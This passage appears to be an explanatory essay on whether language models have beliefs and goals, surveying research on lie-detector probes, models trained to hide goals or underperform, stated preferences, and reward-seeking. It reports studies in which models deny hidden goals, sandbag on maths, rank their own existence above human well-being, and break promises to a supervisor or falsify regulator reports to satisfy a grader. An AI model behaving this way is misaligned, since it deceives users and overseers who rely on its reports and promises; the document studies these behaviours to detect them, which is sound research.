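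*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides a good test of whether models use these internal states, by examining when they retract their answers. Models tended to retract answers that their internal states marked as incorrect and to stand by those marked as correct, even where the marking was wrong. Editing the activations towards "correct" suppressed retractions, and editing them towards "incorrect" made retractions much more common. The marking therefore affects behaviour and, like a belief, can do so even when it is false.

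All four standards come in degrees, as they do for people, whose beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. They are also partly pragmatic, because Herrmann and Levinstein want a representation that functions as a belief inside the model and that researchers can find and interpret. Uniformity depends most on the aim of finding and interpreting it. If a model stored truth differently for every topic, they would accept that in some sense it had beliefs but deny that it had a single belief-like representation. If someone invented a tool that could follow the pattern from topic to topic, the same model could meet the standard without having changed. This is reasonable in a standard for measurement, but it means that failing the standard is weaker evidence against belief than passing it is evidence in favour.

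Mendozza and Søgaard tested language models against all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (July 2026). They applied linear probes both to the main stream of activations that runs through a model's layers and to single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Editing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour, which supports the claim that they meet the standard of use. Training the probes on varied data produced directions of truth that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

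Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single attention heads particularly encouraging. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief if it functions roughly as one. The results clearly improve on the probes of 2023, though coherence, where those probes failed most plainly, is still the weakest of the four criteria. To meet the use criterion, the model's behaviour should change in the way a changed belief would lead it to, given the model's aims.

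### From a belief probe to a lie detector

Even a perfect belief probe would show only whether what a model writes matches what it believes. It could rule out an honest mistake about the ticket, but it would not reveal the chatbot's aims, so it could not distinguish lying from playing a part.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach, training linear probes on pairs of prompts, one inducing honesty and the other deception. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probes caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

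A deeper problem lies in the examples themselves. To label a response as deceptive, researchers must already have decided what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe how this can go wrong:

- **Reflex.** Researchers can fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. It may have learned only a reflex, and no more be trying to make Alice believe something than a stick insect is trying to fool a bird.
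- **Role-play.** One prompt from a benchmark for honesty casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but surrounded its reply with descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, although the model seems to have been writing fiction.
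- **Changed belief.** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to talk it out of this. They think the prompt may really have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but honest.

In each case, the difficulty is that we have to work out beliefs and desires together. With an animal, we can at least assume that it wants food and safety, and infer what it believes from its actions. With a chatbot, we don't know what it believes or what it wants. In a plain conversation, we can't even compare its words with its actions, because it produces only words.

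Many researchers now set aside the intent to deceive and look for statements that the model believes to be false. This makes examples easier to collect, but Smith and colleagues point out that the same three difficulties arise in deciding what the model believes.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle the question of role-play by definition. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as its default, helpful assistant. Their reason is practical: someone who reads that the Moon landing was staged has received the same falsehood whatever was going on inside the model. They had three models adopt 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested eight earlier probes on the results. Many of the probes failed, especially when true and false answers followed the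 same persona prompt.

To find out why, they built tests that set truth against another feature. In one, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". A probe that tracks obedience to instructions instead of truth will score the wrong answer higher. A second test separated truth from how likely the wording was, and a third separated it from what the persona believed. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. This is the opinion problem again, with features researchers had not thought to rule out. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts together with answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three.

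It is less clear whether a model still holds the default assistant's beliefs while it plays a role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that adopting a persona moves a model's internal representation of truth only part of the way towards the persona's view. On that evidence, the model is not clearly being honest or deceptive when it speaks as the persona.

### Models trained to lie

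Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, wanted models that lie and whose beliefs they could check. They surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to conceal something and found little evidence that most of these models believed what they were supposedly hiding. They then trained 13 of their own. One learned to assume that the user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. It used the feminine "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only the denials where the model's written reasoning showed the belief.

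On lies induced by prompts, three detectors that did not read this reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 (guessing would score 0.50). On the trained liars, they fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A second language model that did read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible there, which gave it an advantage. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that testing detectors is circular, because establishing that a model has a hidden belief already means detecting a lie. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that they can detect in some other way. Cooney and colleagues judge that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though a detector could still be useful as one clue among several in an audit.

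Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better results on tests that included seven models of the same kind from Cooney and colleagues. They trained larger probes, which read many layers and tokens at once, on about 153,000 conversations. To avoid guessing at hidden beliefs, they trained mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation. They then tested the probes on models that denied having a hidden goal. The text alone isn't enough to identify a lie in these tests, because the same denial can be false from one model and true from another.

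They measured how often a probe ranks a lie above an honest denial; guessing would score 50%. The probe scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, and 81% and 83% on the two with a secret about the user's gender. The models evidently contain the information needed to detect a lie, but on this test a much simpler method extracted it about as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median score for this method was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

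One of the eight models had learned to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials when the prompt described an enterprise customer, but only 2% of the same denials when it described a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users does not believe it has the goal. If so, a belief probe measures the beliefs of whichever persona is active, and an audit with the wrong persona active would find nothing.

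The probe did worst, at 63%, on a model trained to underperform on mathematics questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model doesn't believe it has a hidden goal unless something reminds it. Results from another tool for interpreting activations gave this some support, and when they added an example of the model's underperformance to the conversation, the score rose to 93%. They may be right. But whenever a probe misses a supposed lie, either the probe has failed or the model had no contrary belief, and researchers who can always choose the second explanation will never find a fault in the probe. The reminder experiment doesn't fully settle which explanation is correct, because once the example is in the conversation, the model's denial contradicts earlier text, and the probes had learned to detect that kind of falsehood.

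## Whether a model's behaviour shows stable beliefs and goals

Probes and interventions can show that a model represents a claim as true and uses it. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that such findings are too fragile to establish what a model believes or what goals it has unless researchers also study how it behaves in many different situations.

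One of their reasons is that a probe may not be able to tell believing a claim from merely accepting it. The philosopher Michael Bratman used "acceptance" for treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer can accept her client's innocence while preparing the case and set the assumption aside at home. Like a belief, an accepted claim guides behaviour, fits with other claims and may turn up across subjects. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across settings, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. If an airline told its chatbot to treat every ticket as refundable, a probe might find the same "refundable" state as in a chatbot that had read this in the fare rules. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the chatbot does.

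Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. One has to watch birds fly and then ask what feathers contribute, because nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. To study a language model, they would vary its training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

Herrmann and Levinstein turned to models' internals because they thought behaviour reveals too little, and Goldstein and Levinstein stress that we have "perfect internal access" to models. Friedman and Duede reply that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for attributing beliefs and goals. On some theories, a desire is a loose set of tendencies, such as pursuing something, noticing news about it and seeing reasons for it, and these show up only across many situations.

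The two sides partly agree. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires that editing a belief-like representation change what the model does, and Friedman and Duede accept that work on internals can be valuable. The premise that models offer too little behaviour is also weaker now that agents carry out long tasks, though researchers can't separate beliefs from desires by observing more actions unless they control one of the two.

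### What agents add

Beliefs and desires require an action disposition, a stable tendency to act in ways that would bring about some outcome. Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the objection that language models can't have one because they only produce text. They reply that some models already control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires.

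Goldstein and Levinstein first look at games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT running on GPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder. With GPT-4, the offers did not change, but the chatbot asked for less as responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. It is a weak sign, since the earlier round may just have made generous language more likely.

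Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write and debug code across many files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a plan and then follow it. The natural explanation is that they have beliefs about the code, want to meet the user's specification and intend to carry out their current plan.

Goldstein and Levinstein have three doubts about this explanation. One is that the user sets the agent's goals, so its desires may only reflect its instructions. But employees also get many of their aims from someone else and still pursue them. Safety depends more on what an agent does when its instructions don't cover a situation, or when they conflict with something else that training has taught it to do.

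Another objection is that agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they don't build up lasting beliefs. This counts more against long-term beliefs than against beliefs in general. A person who can't form new memories can still believe that the kettle is on and want tea. Developers can also give agents notes that carry over between sessions.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) argues that current alignment methods are "shallow" because fine-tuning gives a model tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt, rather than the ability to deliberate about what it ought to do. Goldstein and Levinstein develop this point, arguing that pre-training, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all shape an agent's behaviour at once, with no clear ranking among them. What looks like a goal might then be a mix of competing tendencies.

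### Is there one agent behind the answers?

Such a patchwork would explain why slightly rewording a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. A chatbot whose answer about refunds changes with the traveller's wording is a problem for both interpretationists and representationalists.

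One of Goldstein and Levinstein's replies is that each conversation involves a separate agent. A model that writes poems on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday would be two agents, and only the second would want to win at chess. David Chalmers defends a related view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He argues that we talk to something tied to a thread of conversation, not to the model as a whole or a particular piece of hardware. On this view, two people using the same model at the same time are talking to different things.

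Chalmers describes these conversational partners as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that holds the belief. Researchers can therefore ask what a chatbot quasi-believes without first settling whether it really believes anything, which might require more, such as consciousness. But they still need a stable pattern of behaviour to interpret.

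Dividing a model into many agents only partly solves the problem of inconsistent behaviour. An agent that lasts for a single answer can't contradict itself, so we could make any behaviour look consistent by making the agents short-lived enough. The division is informative only if there is enough consistent behaviour within a conversation to explain. It also affects how we assess safety. An agent that exists only within one conversation can't carry a plan into the next unless it leaves notes. But a model's agents all share its weights, so the same unwanted aim could arise in thousands of them.

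Goldstein and Levinstein also reply that the instability may be superficial. A model might have one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and say different things because users want to hear different things. Its answers would then be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. But this explanation can fit any answer, because someone can always suppose that the model expected the user to like it. To test the explanation, researchers need to know independently what the model believes the user wants.

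### Arguing a model out of its beliefs

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models' beliefs stay stable within a conversation. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on, so people usually protect it even when they can't answer an argument against it. The researchers tried to persuade models that the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, evolution is false, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 5.

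The researchers' script contained 20 challenges, none of which offered evidence about the claim itself. Some were assertions that the model was only repeating training data it could not check. Others were appeals to friendship or trust, attempts to use the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticisms of its way of arguing. The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, with five fresh conversations for each combination of model and claim.

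In the supplement to an earlier version of the study, Sokol and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted on all five claims. GPT-5.2 did not give way once in 65 turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eventually ended a conversation. In the later version, every model gave way, which is compatible with the earlier result because the researchers kept going. When models resisted the initial challenges, the researchers argued that something unable to verify its own reasoning cannot reject any particular claim. If that failed, they criticised the model's style of argument, for example by accusing it of conceding a point and then gracefully avoiding its consequences.

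The finding that every model gave way is weaker than it sounds, because a model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in any of the five conversations. Sokol and colleagues give no rates and did not test the same arguments on people. Some models also recovered. In the earlier supplement, Gemini 3 Pro said evolution was false, then took it back when the user pressed for a final statement.

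Appeals to friendship are also a clearer test of whether a model's beliefs are stable than arguments about its evidence. A model that agrees the Earth is flat for the sake of friendship has changed its answer for no good reason, whereas one that suspends judgement because it can't verify its training data has at least responded to an argument about how reliable its evidence is. People who are persuaded that their textbooks were forged should also become less confident. The newer models were better at resisting the appeals to friendship.

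It is also unclear whether the models changed their beliefs or only their words. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described horizons and sunsets on a flat Earth, which is equally consistent with a changed belief and with storytelling. GPT-5.2 refused to affirm that the Earth was flat but offered to treat it as a premise for the conversation, which is close to Bratman's distinction between accepting a claim and believing it. Researchers could check whether the model's internal representation of the claim's truth changed, or ask the same model to plan a long flight and see whether it still treats the Earth as a globe.

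A small experiment may be the most informative on stability. Sokol and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality and argued with it about the Moon landing. It eventually suspended judgement and, when pressed for a number, gave 50%. They conclude that its earlier firmness came from how it had been trained to argue, not from a stable view of the world. One persona and one claim are weak support for that conclusion. Still, anyone who relies on a model's commitments to keep it safe should test them over long conversations and under different personas. The experiment is less relevant to the fear that an AI system will defend its goals against change, because it tested factual claims, not goals.

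### What models say they want

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for desires in 23 models by repeatedly asking them which of two possible outcomes they would prefer. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked about each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

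They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. Because a model doesn't always make the same choice, each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², which measures how much it fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1.5, the property right has a mean of 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5. The difference in means is 1, and the square root of the summed variances is also 1. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until these probabilities match the model's choices as closely as possible.

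A good fit means the choices look as if they came from a single ranking. Larger models fitted better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Some rankings were disturbing, with certain models ranking their own existence above human well-being. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

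But a consistent ranking is not enough to show a desire, because Stalnaker's definition ties desire to action, and choosing "A" or "B" in a questionnaire does not bring about either outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other models judged each pair of entries without seeing the outcomes.

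The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of comparisons, no better than chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. Yet the models could do better, as their entries won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman told them to try hard. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%.

The models may have suspected that the sponsor was imaginary, but another result makes this explanation less likely. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no outcome at stake, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. So the models did respond to outcomes in this kind of prompt. This result also complicates the conclusion that they lack desires. We would expect something that wants to avoid harm to write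 worse when good work would cause harm, although the worse writing could also be a weaker form of the refusal that training produces.

Other evidence on stated preferences is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices of task are consistent with how motivated they say they are by each task. This differs from Zhou and Ackerman's test, which kept the task the same and changed only the outcome, because liking a task may simply go with being good at it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions about their preferences to predict their choices in the final round of games,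 when they had no later round to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

A safety argument that infers an alarming goal from an alarming ranking therefore needs to show that the ranking affects what the model does. But Zhou and Ackerman's result does not prove that models are safe. They did not test the most capable models, and the writing tasks let models pursue an outcome only by writing well. An agent with access to a company's systems has many more ways to pursue one.

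### Fixing beliefs to find goals

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate a model's beliefs from its goals. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may come to do what its developers intend or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

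The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. Suppose one copy of a model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones, while a second copy learns the reverse. The first copy should write double quotation marks if it aims to please users and single ones if it aims to satisfy the grader. If the first copy uses single quotation marks more often than the second, the best explanation is that the model is trying to satisfy the grader, because the copies differ only in what they were taught about who prefers what.

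Højmark and colleagues taught the models these beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. The documents described what graders, users or OpenAI's leadership preferred, but never how a model had behaved, so that the models would have no behaviour to copy. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

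The researchers found that they had to give the two parties opposite preferences. In early trials, they took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that EU law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The change in its behaviour therefore didn't reveal whom it was trying to please.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, which they attribute to that model's training. Until someone confirms this explanation, it is safer to use the method to compare two versions of a model than to determine whom a single model favours.

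For their main result, they compared four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and EU law. Behaviour changed much less over training when the conflict did not involve the grader.

The researchers then tried a conflict that mattered more than quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often two of the versions broke it:

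| What the documents taught | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could succeed by falsifying reports to a regulator. The late version kept its promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly broke them when it believed only the leadership cared.

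This is the kind of evidence needed under Stalnaker's definitions. The model's behaviour changes with its beliefs as it would if the model had a single goal, across matters as different as punctuation and lying. The evidence also supports Goldstein and Levinstein's idea that a stable aim could underlie varied outputs, though the aim here is to satisfy the grader, not the user.

This evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to vary with the type of task. The documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The early version broke fewer promises after either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets discussed honesty. The method also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals.

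That last distinction matters for the more serious safety arguments, which depend on the premise that AI systems will have goals that reach beyond the current task and will plan to protect them. The experiment supports a more modest premise, that training can give a model an aim its developers did not intend, but it doesn't test for goals that reach beyond the task. It also shows why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against an unintended aim, since a late version of o3 that expects the grader to reward honesty will keep its promises nearly as reliably as a model that cares about honesty.
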